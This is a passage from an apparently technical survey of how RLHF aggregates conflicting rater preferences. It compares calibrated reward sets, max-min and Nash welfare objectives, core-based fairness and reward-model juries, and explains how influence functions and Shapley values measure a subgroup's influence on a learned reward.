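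In practice the developer can't copy raters' full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the vote shares and the second to the remaining error, readjusting the weights after each addition.

They trained sets of eight rewards, starting from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. On held-out prompts, two to four rewards were enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward that predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because two opposite rewards with equal weight would always predict a 50–50 split, which is closer to the actual vote than any unanimous prediction when the majority is smaller than 75%. In one of the datasets, MultiPref, the average majority was 63%. An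 ordinary Bradley–Terry reward would have been a fairer comparison because it also predicts percentages.

The rewards in each set ranked answers differently, so they weren't eight copies of the same reward. But this doesn't show that any of them matches a real group of people.

### Perfect calibration can leave a group out

Pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee output proportionality, even if the fit is perfect. In the example of the three replies, one calibrated set has a reward for each group, weighted 45%, 35% and 20%. If the developer tunes a model on each reward and picks among them by weight, A appears 45% of the time, B 35% and C 20%. But this set matches the same votes equally well:

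| Ranking given by the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% |
| A, C, B | 20% |
| B, C, A | 55% |

None of these rewards puts C first, so the 20% of raters who want practical advice would never get it. Kim and colleagues' rule would give it to them 16.7% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of rewards can fit the same votes, and that pairwise data can't show how often people would rank an answer first among several. They suggest asking raters to rank larger sets of answers or pick the best one, which would also make random dictatorship possible.

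Calibration also reproduces raters' mistakes, because it is meant to match the votes as they are. If the 45% who favour A flip a coin on 40% of their comparisons, A gets only 36% of the vote, so rewards that put A first can have at most 36% of the weight in total. The consistent 30% from the earlier example would get 55% of the weight.

Removing extreme rewards can also hurt minorities. Halpern and colleagues worry that a calibrated set may include rewards that endorse behaviour most people strongly reject. They prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning rewards that disagree with the population much more often than the best single reward does, without changing the predicted vote shares much. Suppose that 90% of raters agree on every pair and the other 10% always want the opposite. The majority's reward disagrees with a random rater 10% of the time, and the minority's does so 90%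 of the time. If the developer removes rewards that disagree more than five times as often as the best one, the minority loses its only reward. This happens even if the minority's view is harmless, because the cutoff depends only on how often a reward disagrees with raters.

### When is it wrong to mix answers?

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use a set of rewards, after tuning a separate model on each:

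- The developer can pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. They recommend this for creative work such as writing stories or generating images, where variety is useful.
- The user can state a preference and get the model that fits it best.
- The system can collect an answer from every model, then show them all or combine them into one statement.

Picking at random is the only one of these methods that makes a single stream of answers proportional, but it works badly for some disagreements. In Kim and colleagues' style task, 20% of raters wanted unfriendly answers. A proportional model would give every user an unfriendly answer one time in five, including the 80% who wanted friendly ones. Letting users choose a style would serve both groups better, and so would Brodkey and colleagues' method, which gives different groups different answers. But Halpern and colleagues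 warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers, which is one reason they keep the number of rewards small.

Mixing is harder to defend when raters disagree about a fact. A minority that is wrong isn't entitled to have the model repeat its mistake, because its members presumably want a true answer.

Proportional answers can be unsafe for dangerous requests, even when few raters prefer the harmful answer. If 3% of raters prefer an answer that explains how to make a weapon, and the model gives such an answer 3% of the time, a user who keeps asking has a 50% chance of getting the instructions within 23 attempts and a 95% chance within 100. For matters of taste, it is an advantage that repeated asking turns up less common answers. A user who wants practical advice about grief, which Kim and colleagues' rule gives 16.7% of the time, has a 52% chance of seeing it within four attempts.

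Halpern and colleagues would also make an exception for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they don't want a model to mirror the population's opinions and think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that too many refusals make a model less useful, and that seemingly neutral answers may still be framed in a biased way. The exception is reasonable, since a chatbot that randomly defended one side of the abortion debate to some users and the other side to the rest would satisfy hardly anyone. But it removes proportionality from the questions on which minorities may have the most reason to fear being outvoted. Showing several views side by side would represent them without leaving each user's answer to chance, though someone must still decide how many views to include and how much support a view needs.

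## Do other fairness rules protect minorities better?

A developer can choose a training objective that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise do badly, instead of aiming directly for proportional answers. Max-min maximises the utility of the worst-off group, and Nash welfare maximises a product of everyone's utilities. Both can stop a majority from deciding everything, but max-min can let a small group dominate instead. Both rules also need information about raters that their votes don't provide.

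### One case, three objectives

Suppose 90% of people want answer A and 10% want answer B. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. If the model gives A with probability p, each member of the majority has an expected utility of p, and each member of the minority has 1 − p.

Average utility is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). It rises with p, so the best policy always gives A.

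Max-min maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0.5, so the model gives each answer half the time.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a different idea from the Nash learning described earlier. Maximising the product of everyone's utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, weighted here by population:

0.9 × log(p) + 0.1 × log(1 − p)

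At the maximum, 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9. The model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, which is exactly proportional.

If the minority cares less and gains only 0.2 from B, max-min has to equalise p and 0.2(1 − p), so p falls to 1/6 and the model gives B 83% of the time. Everyone gets a utility of 0.17, although always giving A would average 0.9. Nash welfare still gives A 90% of the time, because log(0.2(1 − p)) equals log(0.2) + log(1 − p), and the constant doesn't affect the best p.

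Max-min also doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so the results would be the same if the minority were 0.1% of the population. If its members gain g from B, the model gives B with probability 1/(1 + g), so the less they care about B, the more often they get it. Giving priority to the worst-off is a respectable moral position when low utility means hardship, but it is much harder to defend when someone has low utility only because they have a mild preference about the length of an answer.

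### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the max-min objective to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. Pooling fits the reward to an average of the groups' votes, so it must differ from the reward of any group with distinctive preferences. If each reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, they prove that

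distance between the pooled weights and a group's own weights ≥ ε × (1 − s) / (4D)

where s is the group's share of the votes, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With a 90/10 split, this minimum distance is nine times larger for the minority than for the majority. A second theorem turns the distance into a minimum loss of reward, compared with a policy tuned for that group alone.

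This explains why pooling tends to fail minorities, but it doesn't support max-min in particular. When groups want conflicting things, any policy they share gives at least one group less than a policy made for that group alone would. In the 90/10 case, max-min gives each group half of what its own policy would.

The method first sorts raters into groups, much as PA-RLHF does, though the developer must choose the number of groups. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model makes that rater's votes most probable, refits each model on its assigned raters' votes, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then tunes a single policy. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

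Chakraborty and colleagues first tested max-min on GPT-2, which completed film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test didn't involve a real conflict between the two groups' preferences.

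They then tuned a larger model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. The table shows averages over the three pairs. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the tuned model's answer over the untuned model's.

| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
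| One reward, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, first group six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

With a single reward, the second group does worse as its share shrinks, and the reward model becomes less accurate for that group. On one of the pairs, its accuracy fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 42.0% when the first group was ten times as large.

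The advantage of max-min is less certain. Its reward models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where the differences are small. Each underlying win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The experiment also doesn't test the most important case, where the method has to learn a minority's reward from few votes.

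### Too few votes to learn from

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min training performs poorly when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and it needed roughly 20% to come close to parity with the majority.

They attribute this to estimation error. Max-min learns each group's reward from that group's votes alone, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. If the minority casts 1% of 10,000 votes, the error in its reward is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Max-min may therefore protect the minority based on a mistaken estimate of what it wants.

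On this explanation, the result depends on the number of votes, so 20% isn't a natural threshold. A group with 1% of a very large dataset could have plenty of votes. Max-min doesn't depend on population shares, so a developer using it has no reason to keep the panel proportional and could recruit equal numbers from each group.

The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose is to learn part of the reward from everyone. They assume that groups care about a common set of K traits, such as length or correctness, and differ in how much weight they give each one:

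reward for a group = w₁ × trait 1 + w₂ × trait 2 + … + w_K × trait K

All the votes are used to learn the traits, so the minority's votes only have to determine its K weights. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a stronger bound, in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That bound can't hold for very small groups, because if a minority cast no votes, no number of votes from other people could determine its weights.

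They tested the method on film reviews and on school maths problems. For the reviews, everyone liked short ones, but only the minority also wanted positive ones. For the maths problems, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score for the tuned model's answers.

| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
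|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits clearly helped on film reviews. On maths it helped the smallest minorities, but ordinary max-min did better for minorities of 15% and 20%. Max-min did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and the shared-trait scores mostly fell as the minority grew. These maths results are hard to explain by the amount of data, so differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

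A third task used chatbot conversations. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority, which was the worse-off group, cared mostly about harmlessness. With a 1% minority, sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The new method therefore did worse by the max-min standard, which considers only the worst-off group.

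These experiments used only simulated groups, whose members shared a trait by design. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, though they suggest that the earlier sorting method could provide this information.

### What could a coalition get with its own share?

Max-min protects only the groups that a developer has identified. The core, an idea from cooperative game theory, protects every possible set of people. Suppose any coalition could control a share of the model's answers equal to its share of the population, but would get no value from the rest. A policy is in the core if no coalition could use its share to make some of its members better off than they are under that policy, and none worse off.

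In the 90/10 case, the minority could use its 10% to give B every time, which would be worth 0.1 to each member. It therefore has a valid objection to any policy that gives B less than 10% of the time, such as always giving A. The majority could use its 90% to give A, so it has a valid objection to any policy that gives A less than 90% of the time, such as the even split under max-min. The only policy in the core gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, which is the policy that Nash welfare chooses.

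A policy that maximises Nash welfare over individuals is always in the core. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives a short proof of one version of this result, and the same argument works for utilities. In a population of N people, let Uᵢ be person i's utility under the Nash policy and Vᵢ their utility under some other policy.

1. Moving a tiny amount of probability towards the other policy changes the sum of log utilities in proportion to the sum of Vᵢ/Uᵢ, minus N. At the maximum this can't be positive, so the ratios add up to at most N.
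2. Suppose that a coalition of c people could do better by using its share, c/N, on the other policy. Then (c/N) × Vᵢ is at least Uᵢ for every member and greater for at least one.
3. Each member's ratio is then at least N/c, and at least one is greater, so the coalition's ratios alone add up to more than N. That contradicts the first step.

The core comes closer than max-min to ruling out domination because nobody has to list the groups in advance. But this argument assumes the developer knows every person's utilities.

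### First choices or overall benefit?

Caiata and colleagues distinguish two versions of the core. The outcome core counts each person's utility, as above. The procedural core counts only how often a person's favourite option appears, which they call that person's decision share. They study multi-armed bandits, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and each person receives a reward, but the definitions also apply to a chatbot's answers.

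The outcome core and the procedural core can disagree sharply. Suppose there are only two people. The first values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. The policy that maximises Nash welfare always gives B. It is in the outcome core because the first person gets 0.99, far more than the 0.5 available from controlling half the answers. It isn't in the procedural core, because the first person's favourite never appears. The procedural core requires an even split, which raises the first person's utility by 0.005 and lowers the second person's by 0.5.

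Caiata and colleagues accept this drawback because they think an equal say matters in its own right. They cite psychological research on fair procedures, including the story of a woman who left traffic court angry after the judge dismissed her case without hearing her evidence. The story supports giving people a hearing, but it doesn't show that people want their first choice to appear a fixed share of the time, even when this leaves others worse off. Chatbot users also rarely see the process that produced an answer.

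The procedural rule is also sensitive to small differences in utility. If the first person valued B at exactly 1, both answers would count as favourites and the rule would always give B. A difference of 0.01 in one person's utility changes B's probability from 100% to 50%, and learned rewards are rarely that precise. The learning algorithm that Caiata and colleagues propose reduces this problem by treating an option as a possible favourite until the data rule it out.

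In 7,776 simulated cases, the procedural rule gave up little total utility or equality, while rules based on outcomes gave up more in equal representation. But the simulated utilities clustered around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people usually got something even from answers they didn't favour. The loss could be much larger where people strongly dislike each other's favourites.

If everyone has a single favourite, a policy in the procedural core gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship does the same. A developer who has only pooled pairwise votes can't implement either one.

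### Letting individual rewards vote

A developer can get around that obstacle by learning a reward for each rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a pipeline that learns a small set of basis rewards from everyone's comparisons and represents each rater as a weighted mix of them. Adding a rater requires learning only a new set of weights, which earlier research did with as few as ten comparisons. For each request, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer can add new jurors without relearning the basis rewards.

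Voting by rank removes an important advantage of consistent raters. Freedman points out that multiplying a juror's reward by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example, a consistent 30% outvoted an inconsistent 70% who wanted answer B. If the developer fitted each rater's reward to 20 comparisons on the disputed question, the fitted reward would match the preference of nearly all the consistent raters and about 86% of the inconsistent ones. B would then get about 60% of the jury's votes, compared with 45% of the pooled votes.

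Ranking doesn't protect minorities from being outvoted. If 90% of a jury prefers answer A and 10% prefers answer B, any ordinary voting rule will choose A every time. A developer who wanted proportional answers could instead use random dictatorship, which lets one randomly chosen juror decide, since every reward model supplies a complete ranking.

When there are more than two possible answers, the voting rule can change which one wins. Freedman simulated jurors with the supposed moral views of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, then had juries of 30 choose among ten answers to each of three questions. Juries from a single century picked the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's answer under plurality voting and instant runoff, and the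 20th-century jury's answer under the Borda and Copeland rules. The 16th-century jurors made up only a third of the mixed jury, but they agreed with one another far more than the others did, which is an advantage under rules that depend on first choices. Some of the simulated 20th-century traditionalists may also have voted with them.

Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. It can change the result under both the Borda rule and Kim and colleagues' proportional rule. An explicit vote is also easier to audit than a pooled reward, because anyone with access can see how each juror ranked the answers.

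The experiment demonstrates the procedure but provides little evidence about real minorities. Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand and used ready-made basis rewards, one for each of six moral concerns. If a developer learned the basis rewards from votes, a concern that only a small group shares might not get one, and no choice of weights could then represent that group properly.

### What each rule has to know

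Averaging, max-min and Nash welfare all require the developer to compare utilities between people, but in different ways. The table shows how often each rule gives B in the 90/10 case when the scores change. The rule in the last row gives each answer in proportion to how many people rank it first.

| Rule | Original scores | Minority gains only 0.2 | 1 added to the majority's scores | 1 added to everyone's scores |
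|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-min | 50% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Nash welfare | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| First choices | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns matter because votes reveal only differences in reward. Adding 1 to all of the majority's scores makes the majority look well off whatever the model does, so max-min always gives B. Nash welfare ignores the scale of each group's scores but needs a meaningful zero. If everyone gets 2 from the answer they prefer and 1 from the other, nobody is close to zero, and Nash welfare always gives A. Average utility ignores added constants but depends on scale, so it would always give B if the minority gained 10 from B.

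Max-min also depends on how the developer groups raters. Suppose the developer groups them by gender, and 10% of men and 10% of women want B. Both groups have the same average utility, so max-min always gives A. Nash welfare does the same if the developer computes it from group averages. It still gives B 10% of the time if the developer computes it over individuals, but that requires a reward for each person.

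Sorting raters by their votes can also go wrong in the opposite direction. If the method groups careless raters together, their nearly random votes might produce a reward gap of 0.05 in favour of B. With each group's less preferred answer set to zero, max-min would then give B 95% of the time, even though these raters may have no preference between the answers.

The same thing happens to people who do care but vote inconsistently, because their fitted reward gap shrinks too. Max-min gives these raters too much influence, whereas pooling gives them too little. Max-min therefore allows strategic voting, in which a minority gets its favourite answer more often by choosing it less often. If the minority favours B and honestly chooses it in 73% of comparisons, its fitted gap is 1 and the model gives B half the time. If it chooses B in only 55%, the gap falls to 0.2 and the model gives B 83% of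 the time.

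## How can a subgroup's influence on a learned reward be measured?

The most direct way to measure a subgroup's influence is to retrain the reward model without that group's votes and see how much the scores change. Influence functions estimate this change without retraining, and Shapley values divide the credit for a result among several groups. All three methods need a record of who cast which vote. They also measure only how much a group changes the reward, which can be a lot even when most other people can accept the group's view.

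### Retraining without a group

The developer first chooses a target, which can be any number calculated from the reward model, such as the gap between two answers or the error on held-out votes. Then

removal effect = target after retraining without the group − target with everyone included

In the earlier example, a consistent 30% of raters who want answer A outvote an inconsistent 70% who want B. The table shows how the reward gap changes when the developer removes, reduces or relabels the minority's votes.

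| Treatment of the 30%'s votes | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | 0.20 |
| Keep a random half | −0.08 |
| Replace them with coin flips | −0.35 |
| Remove them | −0.50 |
| Reverse them | −0.95 |

The removal effect is −0.70. Keeping half the group's votes also shows that the group would lose if it were much smaller.

Removing a group's votes also removes training data. If the group judged most of the comparisons about religion, a reward model trained without those votes will learn less about religion, whatever the group preferred. Relabelling avoids this because the prompts and the number of comparisons stay the same. The most informative way to relabel is to have other raters judge the same pairs, but they have to be paid.

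Each removal of a subgroup takes a full training run. Developers also need to repeat runs a few times, because two runs on the same data differ by chance. For comparison, they need runs that leave out the same number of randomly chosen raters.

Removing one group at a time can miss the influence of groups that share the same preferences. Suppose two groups, each with 40% of the raters, want A and the remaining 20% want B. A still wins if the developer removes either of the larger groups, so neither seems to matter, but B wins if the developer removes both.

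### Estimating the change with influence functions

An influence function estimates how the target would change if one vote had slightly more weight:

influence of vote i = −(gradient of the target)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on vote i)

The gradient of the loss on vote i shows how changing each of the reward model's parameters would affect its fit to that vote. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the votes. Where the curvature is high, changing the parameters raises the average loss sharply, so one more vote moves them only a little. The gradient of the target converts that movement into a change in the target.

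A group's influence is the sum of the influences of its votes. To predict the effect of removing the group, the developer multiplies this sum by −1/n, where n is the total number of votes. The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and that training has minimized it, which is only roughly true of a large neural network.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They trained the model on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. The model had 42 million trainable parameters, so H would have had 42 million rows and columns. They instead used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences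 then took 92 seconds.

### Finding planted biases

To test whether influence functions could find biased votes, Min and colleagues planted some. In one experiment they took a random 20% of the comparisons and marked the longer answer as the winner, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In the other they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered or agreed with the user more.

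The target was the reward model's error on held-out comparisons without the bias. These were 2,629 comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter answer, for length, and 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic one, for sycophancy. A vote looked suspicious if giving it more weight would increase this error.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen planted vote looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is guessing).

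| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the held-out comparisons (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest held-out comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also found more of the planted votes than GPT-4o or Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro did.

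A threshold that catches 80% of the planted length votes still flags 34% of the others, so only about one in seven flagged votes was planted. Some of the unplanted votes may already have been biased, though.

Min and colleagues then trained on the original labels and had four people, including two of the paper's authors, judge the 100 most suspicious votes without seeing the labels. In the length experiment, they classed 47 of these votes as mislabelled, 38 as correct and 15 as ties, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100. In the sycophancy experiment, they classed 55 of the most suspicious votes and 33 of the random sample as mislabelled.

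This is good evidence that the method finds votes other people would dispute. But "mislabelled" here means the new judges disagreed with the original rater, who may have sincerely preferred the longer answer.

### The target decides whose votes look harmful

The same problem affects a relabelling test by Min and colleagues. They reversed the 9.84% of labels that seemed most likely to reflect length bias, 1.5 times as many as they had planted, and retrained the reward model. The table shows the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

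| Training labels | People chose the shorter answer | People chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Most suspicious 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Min and colleagues suggest that the corrected model beat the original on shorter answers because the correction also removed bias already in the data. However, it did worse on longer answers, which real people had also chosen. The result would look the same if the correction had overruled raters who value detail.

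When the target was the comparisons with longer winners, the detection score fell from 0.800 to 0.202, meaning that the planted votes looked unusually helpful. The target can be small. About 50 comparisons were enough to find the biases, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used 100. Whoever picks those few comparisons therefore decides which votes count as harmful.

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled rater, Bob, who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using Alice's 432 comparisons as the target, they identified which of Bob's 8,218 votes helped or hurt, then adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. The simulation explicitly treats Alice's priorities as correct, but the procedure would work just as well if Bob were equally skilled and had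 different values.

Min and colleagues traced biases, not social groups. They couldn't have added up the influence of, say, older raters, because Anthropic's dataset doesn't link votes to raters. A developer who knows which rater cast each vote could do this with the same compressed gradients.

### Does summed influence predict the removal of a whole group?

Influence functions describe the effects of tiny changes in weight, but removing a group is a large change. In the example of replies to a user who has suffered a loss, 45 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the other 55, in groups of 35 and 20, prefer B. The fitted gap in favour of B is log(55/45), or 0.20. For this single pair, the formula predicts that removing a vote for B lowers the gap by 1/55 and removing a vote for A raises it by 1/45.

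| Group removed | Predicted change in the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +1.00 | Unlimited |
| 35% | −0.64 | −1.01 |
| 20% | −0.36 | −0.45 |

The predictions have the right sign but are all too small. The error is largest for the 45% group because, once that group is removed, all the remaining raters prefer B and the fit would increase the gap without limit.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in real data. For each of five datasets, the researchers built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained the model without each group. They filled most groups with similar examples to make prediction harder. The predicted effects were usually too small but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The researchers also proved that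 this pattern does not hold in general, and constructed artificial data on which the prediction has the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation.

They also measured the influence of individual crowdworkers, who had written sentences for a dataset about whether one sentence agrees with or contradicts another. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on one genre of text often made it worse on another. A subgroup of raters might likewise have little influence overall but a lot on one topic.

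All these models were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than a reward model. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six combinations of datasets and models, including small neural networks. They again chose groups of similar examples, and the correlation between summed influence and the actual effect ranged from strong to near zero.

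They attribute much of the failure to interactions between examples. Two near-copies may each look influential, but adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Their correction adds a second term:

corrected effect = summed effect + ½ × δᵀ × H_f × δ

where δ is the predicted movement of the parameters when the group is removed, and H_f is the curvature of the target. The second term can be split into one contribution for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the target in similar ways. It raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

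The correction would change nothing in the table above, because the target there is the reward gap itself, which has no curvature if each reply has its own score. It can help when the target is an error on held-out votes.

The evidence from a large language model is indirect. Heo and colleagues used influence to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, below the 63.0 from a random choice. With the correction, the average was 66.9. None of these tests used a reward model, so a developer should check summed influence against retraining for at least a few groups before relying on it.

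### Share of influence and share of raters

An obvious test for domination is to compare a group's influence with its size:

influence ratio = group's share of total influence ÷ group's share of raters

The shares have to ignore plus and minus signs. At the best fit the pushes from all the votes cancel out, so the influences add up to zero. In the table above, the predicted changes have sizes of 1.00, 0.64 and 0.36, which gives these ratios:

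| Group | Share of influence | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 1.11 |
| 35% | 32% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 18% | 0.91 |

The 45% have the highest ratio, even though they are the ones who lose to B.

With only two groups, the ratio depends only on group size, regardless of how the members vote. The two influences have to cancel, so each group always has half of the total. A minority of 10% has a ratio of 5 even if the model never gives the answer that minority prefers. The consistent 30% have a ratio of 1.67, and they would have the same ratio if the other 70% were just as consistent and won.

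For a single pair of answers, a group's influence per person is proportional to the distance between its votes and the pooled result. High influence per person therefore shows that a group's votes are unusual, and a group that loses every vote is often the most unusual one. Averaging over many pairs shows where groups differ, but the developer still has to check which group's preferences the reward favors.

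### Shapley values

The Shapley value measures a group's contribution starting from no votes at all. The developer defines v(S) as the value of the target after training on the votes of a coalition S, which is any set of groups. Then

Shapley value of a group = average over all joining orders of [v(with the group) − v(just before it joins)]

For the consistent 30% and the inconsistent 70%, the target is the reward gap in favour of A, which is 0 with no votes. The 30% alone give a gap of 3.0, the 70% alone give −0.5, and everyone together gives 0.20. The 30% add 3.0 if they join first and 0.70 if they join second, so their Shapley value is the average, 1.85. The value for the 70% is −1.65. The two values add up to 0.20 because Shapley values always sum to the total change in the target.

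Unlike summed influence, this method detects the advantage of consistency. If both groups had β = 3, the 30% group's share of the total (again ignoring signs) would be 44% instead of 53%. The method also gives each of the two 40% groups that duplicate each other half the credit, because whichever joins first makes A win.

The drawback is the number of training runs. Three groups can form seven coalitions with at least one member, nine groups can form 511, and 20 groups can form more than a million.

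Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduced this to one run per group. Their method applies to direct preference optimization and similar algorithms. If the developer trains on one source of data after another, each source in theory changes the relative log-probability of two answers by a fixed amount, whatever came before. The score of an answer y for any coalition is then

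score(y) = log π₀(y) + sum over sources i in S of [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)]

where π₀ is the starting model and πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone.

They applied this to nine sources in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Nine training runs gave them scores for all 512 coalitions, including the empty one, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly instead of sampling coalitions. The only approximation was in the scores, which they checked by training four small language models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources. The differences between the reconstructed and the trained models were at most twice as large as those between repeated runs of the same training.

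Tamine and colleagues used scores from three existing reward models as targets, and the choice of target again affected the results. The values broadly agreed across the three models, but two sources stood out under one in particular.

The nine sources are collections of prompts, such as ShareGPT and TruthfulQA, not groups of raters. The shortcut has a serious flaw for rater groups because, in the ideal theory, the amount a source adds doesn't depend on how many votes it contains. If 90% of raters want A and 10% want B, equally strongly and with β = 1, training on the two groups in turn would produce a tie, while pooling their votes would give A a lead of 0.78. The shortcut would therefore measure influence in a training process that gives minorities much more weight than the usual one does.

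Tamine and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on their smallest model, and the resulting models disagreed on only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs. But the sources mostly cover different prompts, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when groups want opposite answers to the same prompt. If there are only a few groups, a developer can avoid the problem by training on every coalition's pooled votes.

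### High influence from a compromise view

The example of replies to a loss has only three groups, so every coalition can be listed. The 45% group ranks the replies A, B, C, the 35% group ranks them B, C, A, and the 20% group ranks them C, B, A. The table gives each reply's Borda score when only some of the groups vote.

| Groups that vote | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 50% | 0% | A |
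| 35% | 0% | 100% | 50% | B |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 100% | C |
| 45% and 35% | 56% | 72% | 22% | B |
| 45% and 20% | 69% | 50% | 31% | A |
| 35% and 20% | 0% | 82% | 68% | B |
| All three | 45% | 68% | 38% | B |

B wins in exactly the coalitions that contain the 35% group, so in every joining order B starts to win when that group joins. If the target is 1 when B wins and 0 otherwise, the 35% group has a Shapley value of 1 and the other groups have 0. Dividing that value by the group's share of the raters gives a ratio of 2.9, which looks like domination.

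Yet everyone else ranks B second. B wins when all three groups are included because the 45% rank it above C and the 20% rank it above A. Those rankings get no credit because they aren't enough to make B win without the 35%.

A value of 0 also understates the other groups' power. A would win if the 20% ranked the replies A, C, B instead, and C would win if the 45% ranked them C, B, A. But neither group could make its own favourite win by changing its votes.

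A group can have the same Shapley value and leave most people much worse off. If the 20% do six times as many comparisons per person as everyone else, they cast 60% of the votes. C then wins in every coalition that contains them and in no others.

| | Equal work | The 20% do six times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Winning reply | B | C |
| Group with a Shapley value of 1 for that win | 35% | 20% |
| Raters who get their first choice | 35% | 20% |
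| Raters who get their second choice | 65% | 35% |
| Raters who get their last choice | 0% | 45% |

High influence can therefore mean that a group holds the compromise view, so a developer has to consider it alongside each group's satisfaction with the result. Even a compromise leaves some raters less satisfied than another result would. Without the 35%, A would win, which would suit the 45% better but give the 20% their last choice.

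The pooled reward can't measure how satisfied each group is, because it gives B the same score for every group. The developer has to ask members of each group to judge the tuned model's answers, ideally against answers from a model trained on their own group's votes.

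## What would show that no subgroup controls the outcome?

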